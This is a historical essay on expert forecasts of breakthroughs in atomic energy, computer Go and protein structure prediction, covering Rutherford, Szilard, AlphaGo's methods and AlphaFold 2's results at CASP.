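That same month Hahn and Strassmann found barium in their irradiated uranium. Lise Meitner, who had worked with Hahn until she fled Germany, and her nephew Otto Frisch explained it by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid. A neutron makes the drop wobble and stretch, and the electric repulsion between its two ends pushes them apart until the drop splits at the neck. Each fission releases about 200 MeV, so fissioning a kilogram of uranium releases about as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT.

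Szilard heard about the discovery of uranium fission from the physicist Eugene Wigner in January 1939, and saw at once that the fragments ought to emit neutrons. Uranium has about 1.6 neutrons for every proton, while a stable nucleus about half its size needs only about 1.4. The fragments therefore begin with too many and are likely to shed some. Fermi thought the chance of this was only 10 per cent.

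Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor, rented a gram of radium, and had a block of beryllium sent from England. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn used the radium and beryllium at Columbia University to send slow neutrons into uranium. Any fast neutrons that came out had to come from fission, and Zinn had built a detector that could tell them from slow ones. They found fast neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi had been struggling with his own experiment because his source emitted fast neutrons, so he borrowed theirs. Measurements in New York and Paris that spring gave between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission. The correct figure is about 2.5.

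That was enough for a chain reaction in principle, but 99.3 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Slow neutrons are much better at splitting the remaining uranium-235, so Szilard and Fermi had to slow the neutrons down without losing too many. They first tried water, but it absorbed too many neutrons. In July 1939 Szilard's calculations suggested that graphite was promising. Fermi's team then built dozens of test piles of graphite and uranium, and on 2 December 1942 they started a chain reaction, controlled it and shut it down. Control is possible partly because a few neutrons come out late, which gives the operator time to react.

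### Four decades of expert opinion

Rutherford's speech was part of an argument that had gone on for three decades. Badash and colleagues collected opinions from across the period, and the experts disagreed throughout.

| Year | Expert | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | William Ramsay, chemist | Would change the future of the human race if a catalyst could speed up atomic decay |
| 1919 | Oliver Lodge, physicist | A clean fuel that would benefit society, with occasional explosions |
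| 1922 | Francis Aston, physicist | May become humanity's greatest achievement |
| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky, mineralogist | Inevitable, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century |
| 1933 | I. I. Rabi, physicist; Victor La Mer and Samuel Lind, chemists | Agreed with Rutherford |
| 1934 | Albert Einstein, physicist | Fruitless, according to a newspaper headline |
| 1934 | Lev Landau, physicist | Apparently science fiction with charged particles, but possible if neutrons released more neutrons |
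| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie, physicist | Scientists would learn to set off explosive chain reactions |
| 1935 | Arthur Eddington, astrophysicist | No more than "a dream for idle moments" |
| 1936 | Niels Bohr, physicist | Further away the more physicists learned |

The chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked out the theory of radioactive decay with Rutherford, was hopeful for longer than anyone in the table. In 1903 he called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", and about twelve years later he wrote that nobody knew how to release the energy, "not yet". He had also noticed very early that the breakup of one radioactive atom did not cause another to break up, whereas in a chemical explosive each reaction sets off others. Szilard's idea addressed this problem.

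Many of the hopeful experts knew that the energy existed but had no way to release it. Aston made the most precise argument. Four hydrogen atoms weigh about 4.03 units and one helium atom weighs 4.00, so turning hydrogen into helium must release energy. He calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive a large liner across the Atlantic and back. His physics was right, but the process he described is fusion, and no power station runs on it. The optimists were right that usable atomic energy would come, but few of them had good reason to expect it soon.

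Sceptics usually looked at the known methods and found them hopeless, which is why opinion could become gloomier as physics advanced. Eddington had wondered in 1920 whether people would one day use the energy of the atom, but by 1935 he was far more doubtful. Bohr did not think that even an impact violent enough to make a whole nucleus explode would give useful power. Landau was more careful. He said in one sentence which discovery would change his mind, and his answer was a better guide to what happened than any of the confident predictions on either side.

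Some sceptics argued instead that if a chain reaction were possible, it would already have happened in nature. Rutherford told the chemist Arthur Smithells that if atoms could be made to disintegrate in this way, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". In 1939 Frisch reasoned similarly that, since uranium deposits still existed, fission must release too few neutrons for a chain reaction. But ore is impure and not arranged to sustain a reaction, so its survival is weak evidence about what people can do with purified uranium. In 1972 French scientists found that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had in fact sustained natural chain reactions nearly two billion years earlier.

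In a 1923 interview retold in the Evening Star's *The Power of the Atom* (1923), Rutherford doubted that anyone could get useful energy from most atoms, because they had already settled into equilibrium, but he made an exception for uranium and thorium. He was thinking of their natural radioactivity and had no reason to suspect that a neutron could split them.

### Why fission came as a surprise

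Fission surprised physicists despite so much earlier discussion. When Frisch explained it to Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer rejected the claim, using an argument about energy barriers to "prove" that fission was impossible. He changed his mind within hours, when he saw the signals on a colleague's screen, and was soon talking about power and bombs.

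Badash and colleagues blame a lack of imagination. Physicists knew from the measured masses that heavy nuclei would release energy if they split, but nobody seems to have speculated about splitting them. Apart from Landau's remark, only Szilard had seriously considered a chain reaction, and he kept it secret. The historians found scientists almost blindly confident in the future conquest of nature, but giving little thought to how it might happen. Badash and colleagues consider this ordinary human behaviour, since scientists have no special gift of foresight.

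This is fair, but their history also contains a more specific explanation. Physicists could tell from the masses of nuclei that splitting uranium would release energy, but not whether anything could make it split. In the reactions they had seen in heavier elements, a nucleus lost only a small piece, and nobody expected a slow neutron to break the heaviest known nucleus in two. When Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934, they saw new kinds of radioactivity and thought they might have made elements heavier than uranium. Over the next four years, chemists tried to identify as many as sixteen radioactive products and attributed ten of them to such elements. They were fitting the products of fission into the theory they already had. Even Hahn and Strassmann called their result "a drastic step which goes against all previous experience in nuclear physics".

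### Did Rutherford mean it?

The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford was hiding his real opinion. Jenkin's paper *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"*, quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, suggests that Rutherford's later denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible new weapon. If so, the moonshine remark was not a sincere forecast and is not evidence of how well experts predict the future.

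Rutherford did think about the danger. In a public talk in 1916, he hoped that nobody would learn to release the atom's energy until people had learned to live in peace. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also attributes this fear to him. Around 1930, at a Royal Society social event, he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. Hankey took this seriously, though Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether the remark was more than idle talk. Rutherford was also well placed to see what neutrons might do. Kragh recounts that in 1920, twelve years before the neutron was discovered, Rutherford proposed that such a particle existed and predicted that it would easily enter other atoms.

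But he was dismissive in private too, where he had less reason to pretend. He told Smithells that he slept "quite soundly at nights", although that letter probably dates from well before the discovery of the neutron. His anger at Szilard's first scheme seems to have been genuine, and it was justified. Szilard later tried to persuade him that large-scale chain reactions were feasible and that their misuse would be hard to prevent, but Badash and colleagues found no evidence that he succeeded.

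The 1936 lecture is the hardest evidence for Jenkin to explain. If Rutherford had wanted to hide the possibility of using neutrons, he is unlikely to have told an audience that slow neutrons were promising and that the only obstacle was producing enough of them with little energy. Badash and colleagues think he was irritated by wild speculation and hedged a little. Their explanation fits both the moonshine remark and the lecture without assuming a secret policy.

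## Computer Go: a trend extended past a change of method

Forecasters of computer Go had a record of progress to extend, unlike physicists in 1933, when nobody had made any progress towards atomic power. Go programs had been gaining on human players for three decades when Rémi Coulom guessed in 2014 that a win without a handicap was perhaps ten years away. A forecaster who had simply extended that record would have come much closer to the actual date.

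In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Why the chess recipe failed

A chess program lists its possible moves, the replies to each, and the replies to those, then scores the positions at the ends of the branches. If a player has b legal moves at each turn and a game lasts d turns, there are about bᵈ possible games. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, give typical values for both games:

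Chess: 35⁸⁰ ≈ 10¹²³

Go: 250¹⁵⁰ ≈ 10³⁶⁰

No computer can search the full game tree of chess or Go. Chess programs get around this by stopping after a few moves and estimating who is ahead, mostly by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go every stone has the same value, so the estimate depends on which stones will eventually be captured, and that may depend on fighting elsewhere on the board much later.

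*Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) gives figures suggesting that scoring positions was a serious problem even without the huge number of moves. Beginners often play on a 9-by-9 board, which has about 10³⁸ possible positions, compared with 10⁴⁵ in chess. Yet the best programs on the small board had only matched top professionals, while chess programs were far ahead of any human. The comparison is not quite fair, since programmers had worked on chess for longer. Still, many researchers had concluded by the early 2000s that nobody could build or train a good scoring function for Go.

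### Scoring a position with random games

In 2006 Coulom got round this problem with a method he called Monte Carlo tree search. The program scores a position by playing it out to the end many times with random moves and counting the wins. If it wins 73 per cent of the random games after move A and 54 per cent of those after move B, A is probably better.

The program repeats four steps. It follows a promising line of moves to the edge of the tree it has built, plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, adds the result to the record of every position along the line, and adds one new position to the tree. The tree grows deepest where the results are best, although the program also spends some time on moves it has hardly tried. When time runs out, it usually plays the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest win rate, because a move that won 65,000 games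 out of 100,000 is a safer choice than one that won seven out of ten.

Such a program needs only the rules, though programmers soon found that it played better if its random moves included obvious ones, such as saving stones from immediate capture. In August 2009 Fuego, a program from the University of Alberta, beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's best players, on the small board without a handicap.

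On the full board, weaker players place several stones as a handicap before their opponent moves. Each stone is worth roughly one amateur rank. Amateurs rise through the kyu ranks, which count down to 1, and then through the dan ranks, which count up. Professionals have a separate dan scale that goes up to 9.

Handicaps give a rough record of progress. Until 2000, the Ing Cup competition offered prizes to programs that could beat young trainee professionals with smaller and smaller handicaps. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) found that programs gained on average a little under one stone a year in these matches, but the winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year and did not fall at all during another three years. After Coulom's invention, the program Zen gained nearly one dan a year on an online Go server between 2009 and 2013. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone,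 beat two leading professionals with four-stone handicaps, Yoshio Ishida in March 2013 and Norimoto Yoda a year later.

Four stones is still a large gap. In a forum thread, *Man vs Machine article in wired* (2014), one player recalled a popular saying that a top professional would need about four stones to beat a perfect player. Crazy Stone also lost an even match to a strong German amateur, Franz-Jozef Dickhut, although it won the first game.

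### What the forecasters had to go on

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made the 1997 estimate that a computer win might take a hundred years, "maybe even longer". He was a keen player but did not write Go programs, so it is doubtful that he counts as an expert on computer Go. He argued that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of study. This was true, but it showed only how weak the programs were, not how quickly they were improving.

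David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs of the time, told the same newspaper that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and that a program would have to play "smart like a person". He was partly right, since AlphaGo needed something like a player's sense of which moves are good. But it also used search, and nobody had to work out how people think to build it.

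Coulom had much better grounds for his estimate of ten years, because he knew what his own method could do. In *The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can’t Win*, Levinovitz (2014) approved of Coulom's reluctance to make predictions. As a warning against optimism, he pointed out that Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, had given a similar estimate in 2007. But Hsu's ten years still had three left when Levinovitz wrote, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol within that time. Hsu was right about the date, although he had expected the winning program to rely mainly on brute-force search.

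In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that progress had slowed in the past few years but that programs would "eventually" match the best humans, without giving a date. They thought the best way to handle scoring positions was to "skip the evaluation process entirely" and rely on random games with a little knowledge added. This was a fair summary of what had worked until then. Within fifteen months, a program with a learned scoring function had beaten a professional.

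Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought such a win was "at least a decade away", and this phrase has become the usual measure of how surprising AlphaGo was. They cite three sources, dated 2000, 2002 and 2014. The first two were more than a decade old by the time of the match, so the only recent support among them is the *Wired* article with Coulom's guess. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, told Smithsonian Magazine that he had not expected such a win for another five to ten years, but he said this after hearing the result.

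### The networks of December 2014

In December 2014 two teams independently reported training neural networks to predict an expert's next move. Both used deep convolutional networks, which pass an image through many layers of small pattern detectors. Such networks had recently transformed image recognition, and they can treat a Go board as an image of 19 by 19 points.

In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), Clark and Storkey of the University of Edinburgh trained an eight-layer network for four days on a single graphics processor. It correctly predicted 44 per cent of moves in games between strong players on an online server, compared with a previous best of about 41 per cent. It could play without looking ahead, by choosing the move it rated most likely, and it beat GNU Go, an older search program, in more than 85 per cent of games and Fuego in about one game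 in eight. Clark and Storkey estimated its rank at 4 or 5 kyu, which normally takes a person years of study to reach.

Later that month Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) reported a stronger network in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Two of the four researchers, Aja Huang and David Silver, worked at DeepMind. The team's best network predicted 55 per cent of moves, while Huang, a 6-dan amateur, predicted 52 per cent on a sample of the same positions. The team also tested networks of different sizes against GNU Go.

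| Layers | Filters per layer | Moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Larger networks played much better, and neither team had found a size at which the gains stopped. Both teams saw combining the networks with tree search as the next step. Clark and Storkey thought a search that used a network to suggest moves might surpass every existing program. Maddison and colleagues had already tried the combination, and their network with search beat the same network without search in 87 per cent of games.

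The combined program was probably not very strong yet. On the scale that Silver and colleagues use, a player one amateur rank stronger wins about 79 per cent of games, so the combined program's 87 per cent score is a gain of about one and a half ranks. The network alone won 11 per cent of games against a program called Pachi, which puts it about one and a half ranks below Pachi. Adding search would therefore have brought it roughly level with Pachi, a 2-dan amateur. This estimate is crude, because results against one opponent do not carry over exactly to another. But it suggests that the papers showed a promising method, not a program ready to beat professionals.

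Some readers still concluded, correctly, that computers would soon overtake humans. MIT Technology Review's headline about the Edinburgh network said that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players. According to American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014), the article called Go one of the last bastions of human mastery and said it was "about to fall". The economist Arnold Kling responded in a blog post, *How Computers Might Conquer the Game of Go*, that people would soon be studying computers' games. A commenter replied that the article was hype because the Edinburgh program was much weaker than the best existing ones. The commenter was right about the program, but the headline's forecast proved more accurate over the next fifteen months.

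### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search and used neural networks to select which moves to examine and to score the resulting positions. Silver and colleagues built it in stages.

They first trained a 13-layer policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, on 30 million positions from human games. It predicted 57 per cent of expert moves. They also trained a cruder policy that predicted only 24 per cent but chose a move in two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times faster than the network.

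Next they had a copy of the policy network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it to make winning moves more likely. The new version beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. Without any search, it won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, compared with 11 per cent for the network of December 2014.

The last stage was the value network, which estimates from a position alone who will win. Many researchers had thought such a scoring function impossible. At first, the network memorised its training games, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. The team solved this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network played against itself. Human records could not have supplied that many games. Maddison and colleagues, for example, had got their 29 million positions from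 only 160,000 games.

During a game, AlphaGo repeatedly works its way down the tree, choosing at each position the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability the policy network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 40 per cent and another 4 per cent. The first move's bonus starts ten times as large. After the search has tried that move nine times, its bonus has shrunk to 40 ÷ 10 = 4, the same as the untried move's. From then on, the first move needs good results to stay ahead.

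When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it twice, once with the value network and once by playing the game out quickly with the crude policy. It averages the two scores and passes the result back up the tree. When the search ends, it plays the move it has visited most often. The policy network trained only on human games guided the search better than the self-trained version, even though the latter was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because humans consider a wider range of good moves.

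Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. Even when it evaluated positions with its value network alone, without simulating games to the end, it was stronger than any of them. In its match against Fan Hui, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did in its match against the world chess champion.

### The two matches

Fan Hui lost the first of his five formal games in October 2015 by two and a half points and resigned the other four. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* points out that he also played five informal games, with less time per move, and won two. He was a 2-dan professional, well below the best players in the world.

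Lee Sedol, a 9-dan, said in February 2016 that the only question was whether he would win by five games to nil or four to one. He was judging from the October games, and he was probably stronger than the program that played them. But the program had five more months to improve before the match, and only DeepMind knew how much it was improving. AlphaGo won the first three games in March, lost the fourth and won the fifth. Lee made the same kind of mistake as Hut by judging the program's level and allowing too little for its rate of improvement.

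### What a straight line would have predicted

Grace published her analysis in December 2013, five months before *Wired* printed Coulom's guess. She found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, but she did not use this trend to predict when a program would beat the best humans. Crazy Stone was about four stones behind top professionals in March 2013. At one stone a year, it would have caught up in 2017, or in 2018 if we count from its second four-stone win in March 2014.

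| Forecast made | Forecast | Implied date of a win over the best players |
|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | Hut: a hundred years, maybe longer | 2097 or later |
| 2007 | Hsu: about ten years | 2017 |
| March 2013 or March 2014 | One stone a year from a four-stone gap | 2017 or 2018 |
| March 2014, published in May | Coulom: maybe ten years | 2024 |
| July 2014 | Schaeffer and colleagues: eventually | No date |
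| December 2014 | MIT Technology Review: about to fall | Soon |

The straight-line projection missed the date of the Lee Sedol match by one or two years, and Coulom's guess missed it by eight. For programs to take ten years to gain four stones, their progress would have had to slow to 0.4 stones a year, less than half the long-run rate. Coulom had some reason to expect this. The handicap had not changed between 2013 and 2014, and in Grace's data each doubling of computing power gave Monte Carlo programs a smaller gain than the last. Ten years might have been a good estimate if nobody had found a better method. His error, if one can call it that, was to assume that the method he had invented would remain the best one for the next ten years.

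The line gives a much less precise forecast when applied in 1997. A program called Handtalk had just beaten an 11-year-old with an 11-stone handicap, which suggests that programs would catch up with young trainees around 2008 and with top professionals some years later. But strong players who knew the programs' weaknesses could still beat them after giving 25 to 30 stones, which moves the date to the 2020s. Even the most pessimistic of these estimates is about seventy years earlier than Hut's.

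The good result in 2013 was also partly luck. The line passes near March 2016 only because a sudden jump offset what may have been a real slowdown. Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 77 per cent of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it a four-stone handicap, so it was probably four or five ranks stronger. That is four or five years' progress at the usual rate, and nobody could have predicted it by drawing a line through earlier ratings.

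### Method, hardware and money

Silver and colleagues also ran AlphaGo across many machines, using 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs instead of 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. The larger version won 77 per cent of games against the smaller one. On their scale, more than twenty times the hardware improved play by slightly less than one rank.

By Grace's figures, faster machines alone could have done little for the older programs. Each doubling of computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, and one amateur rank is about 230 points. A gain of five ranks would therefore take more than eleven doublings, or a computer nearly 3,000 times as powerful, and the true figure would be higher because the gains shrink with further doublings. Most of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone must have come from its method. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, is further evidence of the importance of method. *Mastering the Game of Go without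 Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that it learned without any human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to nil, using 4 of Google's specialised chips while the earlier version used 48.

However, these comparisons cover only the hardware a program uses while playing. The method would have been impractical without a great deal of computing power for training. In 2008 Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair tried a small convolutional network with one hidden layer, which predicted about 35 per cent of moves and could not play at any reasonable level. Maddison and colleagues used twelve layers and trained them on 50 graphics processors. Some of their lead over Clark and Storkey's Edinburgh team came from this, and some from including the players' most recent moves in the network's input, which the Edinburgh team had deliberately left out. AlphaGo's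 value network then needed 30 million games of self-play.

Few Go programmers could have paid for that. Grace lists Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi among the programs that one or two people had written, and most of the others came from university groups. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, according to a University of Alberta timeline. AlphaGo's larger team broke Grace's stated assumption that when the number of people working on a problem is unknown, one can probably treat it as stable over a few years.

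Before Google announced AlphaGo's win, MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook’s AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine* described a neural-network Go program by Yuandong Tian at Facebook and Yan Zhu at Rutgers University. Even without DeepMind, a program built this way would probably have beaten the best players within a few years. An observer could have seen the method by December 2014, and could have learned from image recognition how quickly such networks were improving, which Go ratings alone did not show. The best error rate on a standard image test had fallen from 15.3 to 7 per cent in two years.

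## Protein structure prediction: surprise without many recorded dismissals

Like Go programmers, biologists who predict the shapes of proteins had a long record of scores from which to project future progress. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 astonished them at least as much as AlphaGo had astonished Go players, but hardly any of them had said in print that such a program was far off.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred of them, drawn from 20 kinds. Most chains fold into one shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2012 they knew about a thousand times as many sequences as shapes (Dill and MacCallum, *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*, 2012). Since one determines the other, a computer should in principle be able to work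 out the shape from the sequence.

It cannot do so by trying every shape. Suppose a chain has 100 amino acids and each can sit in only three positions. That gives

3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes

and a computer that tested ten trillion a second would need about 10¹⁷ times the age of the universe. Cyrus Levinthal raised this puzzle at a meeting in Italy in 1968. Like Rutherford's arithmetic, it rules out only one method. Some real proteins fold in microseconds, because most of their random movements take them a little further downhill in energy, and they never visit most of the possible shapes.

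### The contest and its score

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but some had "predicted" structures they already knew. The biologist John Moult and others therefore started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994. Every two years the organisers send research groups only the sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has published. The groups send back models, and assessors compare them with the experimental structures without knowing who made each model.

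The main score, GDT, measures how close each amino acid in the model lies to its true position once the two structures have been laid over each other:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom. A model with 30 per cent of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 55 per cent within 2, 85 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 67.5.

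Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who were among the assessors in 2020, explain the scale in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. A score near 20 means the model is largely random, 50 means its overall shape is right, and above 95 means it is as accurate as an experiment. The hardest targets are proteins with no known relative whose structure a program could copy. Scores on these targets improved as follows:

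| Contest | Best models for the hardest targets | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | About 20 | Essentially random |
| 2016 | About 40 | Overall shape not yet right |
| 2018 | Over 60 | Overall shape right |
| 2020 | Over 80 | Most details right |

There was almost no progress between 2002 and 2014. The contest's own summary, CASP (2024), matches the last two rows, dating the first correct folds for most proteins to 2018 and accuracy that often rivalled experiment to 2020.

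AlphaFold 2's median score across all targets in 2020 was 92.4. About two-thirds of its models scored above 90, according to a press note quoted in IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14*. On the hardest targets, its nearest rivals scored below 60.

The assessors suspected a trick at first. In August 2020, when they knew DeepMind only as group 427, Nick Grishin said that the group was either close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues had X-ray data on a membrane protein but had failed for almost ten years to work out its structure. They entered the protein in the contest, and because its structure was unknown, no group could have copied the answer. X-ray measurements lack part of the information needed to reconstruct a molecule, but a good enough model can supply it. With group 427's models, they solved the structure readily. The other groups' models were too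 inaccurate to help.

### What specialists had said before 2020

The best-known pessimistic remark is from 1997, when *The New York Times* reported on the second contest under the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". It quoted an organiser who found the results encouraging but "still a very long way from anything that could be useful". The organiser was describing the programs of the day and did not predict when they would become useful. For the hardest targets, the remark remained true for about twenty years.

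Dill and MacCallum were only slightly more hopeful in 2012. They judged the best predictions accurate enough for drug discovery in about 10 per cent of cases and called the other 90 per cent "a challenge". They did not say how long solving the remaining cases would take, but they correctly expected new ways of finding which amino acids touch each other to improve the results.

The organisers were once more pessimistic than these statements suggest. Crow's *Go with the fold* reports that they were close to abandoning the contest until 2014, when one group began to get its predictions almost right. This is better evidence of pessimism than a casual remark, because they were ready to act on it. But the same article, which seems to predate AlphaFold, says some researchers expected a solution "pretty soon".

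The most detailed forecast came from Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who entered his own program in 2018, when the first AlphaFold won. In his blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (December 2018), he wrote that programs might reach an average score of about 85 in four years if the new trend continued. He saw no particular reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas. He also thought people had left the meeting "a bit too optimistic", because DeepMind's entry into the field could happen only once. KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) also gave about four years.

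AlQuraishi saw no real progress on predicting a protein's shape from a single sequence and thought it could be "20 years out". AlphaFold instead compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives. AlphaFold 2 also relies on related sequences, so it did not refute him.

None of these people said that the task AlphaFold 2 performed was decades away. Others may have said so in talks or interviews, but without a dated statement there is no lead time to measure, and this case does not count as a mistaken dismissal like Newcomb's or Rutherford's.

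### What they said afterwards

Statements of surprise are much easier to find. On the day of the announcement, DeepMind's press release, *Developing an AI solution to 50-year-old protein challenge* (2020), quoted Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and president of the Royal Society, as saying that the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". The next day, Why Evolution Is True's *Has the problem of protein folding been solved* (2020) reported that people had expected to wait at least ten more years. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) wrote that month that a solution had "still seemed a long way off".

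Janet Thornton, who had followed the problem for more than 40 years, told Marx in *Episode 1, Predicting protein structure* that she had not expected to get quite this far in her lifetime. *AI revolutions in biology* (2021) said the same of "most of us". Andriy Kryshtafovych, one of the contest's organisers, recalled in *Artificial intelligence is ushering in a revolution in structural biology*, "We couldn't believe that it could be solved."

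These memories of surprise deserve some trust, because the common bias is to remember having expected whatever happened. But saying that a result came "decades" early is also a natural way to praise it in a press release, and someone who never wrote down a date may not have had one in mind.

AlQuraishi is the only one whose memory we can compare with a detailed earlier forecast. In AlQuraishi (2020), *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he said that in 2018 he had privately not expected most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s, which fits his earlier doubts about fine detail. He also corrected readers who were quoting his 2018 post as an accurate prediction. He had expected a typical error of about 4 ångströms by 2022, and AlphaFold 2 reached 1.6 in 2020. His private estimate of ten years was too long by a factor of five, about the same as Coulom's for Go.

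His public forecast was roughly accurate for every group except DeepMind. He noted that the second-best group in 2020 performed about as well as he had expected the field to.

### The signs of progress

Biologists had long hoped to compare a protein with related proteins in other species to work out which of its parts touch. If two amino acids press against each other and a mutation makes one larger, a second mutation that makes the other smaller may restore the fit. Over millions of years, such pairs tend to change together. A program can line up thousands of related sequences, look for positions that vary together, and infer that they are close in the folded protein.

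For years, predicting which amino acids touch from how they vary together worked badly. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also vary together, although they may be far apart. From around 2010, researchers could separate direct links from indirect ones by fitting all the pairs at once (44,850 pairs for a protein of 300 amino acids).

Neural networks then made the contact maps much better. According to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, the best program's precision on contacts between distant parts of the chain rose from 26.7 per cent in 2014 to 74.4 per cent in 2018. AlQuraishi dates the first real impact of deep learning to work by the computer scientist Jinbo Xu, around 2016. AlQuraishi thought the advance at the 2016 contest was about as large as DeepMind's in 2018, though it made few headlines.

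A few weeks before the 2018 results, Xu published a method that predicted the distance between two amino acids instead of just whether they touched. The first AlphaFold did this too, but it kept the whole range of probabilities. In outline, it gave each pair of amino acids at distance d an energy of

−log(P(d) ÷ P₀(d))

where P(d) is the probability the network assigned to that distance and P₀(d) is the probability for a pair in general. A likely distance has a low energy. The program added up the energies and adjusted the chain step by step to lower the total. DeepMind's team had tried more elaborate ways of folding the chain, and discovered halfway through the contest that this simple one was enough.

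AlQuraishi called AlphaFold's result "two CASPs in one" because progress had been about twice as fast as in recent contests. The runner-up had improved by a normal amount, using only contacts and better folding software. He thought Xu's distances combined with the runner-up's software might have rivalled AlphaFold, but the groups worked in secret between contests. AlphaFold made the best model for only about a third of the targets.

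The best scores on the hardest targets rose from about 40 in 2016 to just over 60 in 2018. A straight line through those two points reaches about 80 in 2020, close to the actual result. But two points are a poor basis for a forecast, and anyone who used the whole record since 2002 would have expected much less. AlQuraishi had a sensible reason for caution, since good engineering can produce one large gain and then little more, but he underestimated how much DeepMind could still improve the method.

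### What AlphaFold 2 added

Earlier programs reduced the related sequences to a table of how strongly each pair of positions varied together, which they gave to a neural network. This lost information, because the table covered only two positions at a time. The table also reflected any unrelated sequences included by mistake. AlphaFold 2 works on the sequences themselves. It uses attention, a technique from language-processing programs in which a network learns how much weight to give each part of its input. The program makes a rough estimate of the distances, uses it to give more weight to the most relevant sequences, and then revises the estimate. This helped it with proteins that have few known relatives, on which older methods did badly.

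DeepMind also trained the whole program as one piece. A network that predicts each distance separately can produce inconsistent results. It might put A and B 4 ångströms apart, B and C 4 apart, and A and C 12 apart, which is impossible. Nearly all older programs needed a second stage to find the shape that best fitted the predicted distances, so the network's training did not directly optimize the final structure. Two earlier programs, one of them AlQuraishi's, had done without that stage, but they used less information about related sequences and could not compete with the best. AlphaFold 2 outputs atom positions directly, so training could adjust every part of the program to reduce the error in the finished structure.

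David Jones of University College London, who had advised DeepMind on the first AlphaFold, told Marx that he would have bet on the company winning again in 2020, but the size of its lead still shocked him. He assumed that DeepMind had found a new source of information and was holding it back, but it had used the same information as everyone else. He guessed that universities would have reached a similar solution in about ten years, once they had fast enough computers. He had underestimated how much the existing data could still yield, rather than thinking the problem too hard.

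### Whether the problem is solved

Moult closed the 2020 meeting by saying the problem was solved for single protein chains. Even for single chains there were failures, with five of AlphaFold 2's 93 models scoring below 70. Three of those proteins were parts of larger complexes, and the other two may have been floppy. At the 2022 contest, the best model of one very large protein scored only 24, according to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*.

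Moult had already listed the remaining problems in his opening slides, *Advancing solutions to the Protein Folding Problem* (2020), including complexes of several proteins, proteins that change shape, and disordered proteins, which have no fixed shape. AlQuraishi regarded most of these as engineering problems because researchers now knew roughly how to approach them. He made an exception for folding pathways, the steps by which a protein chain reaches its final shape, which he thought might take 5 years or 100 to solve.

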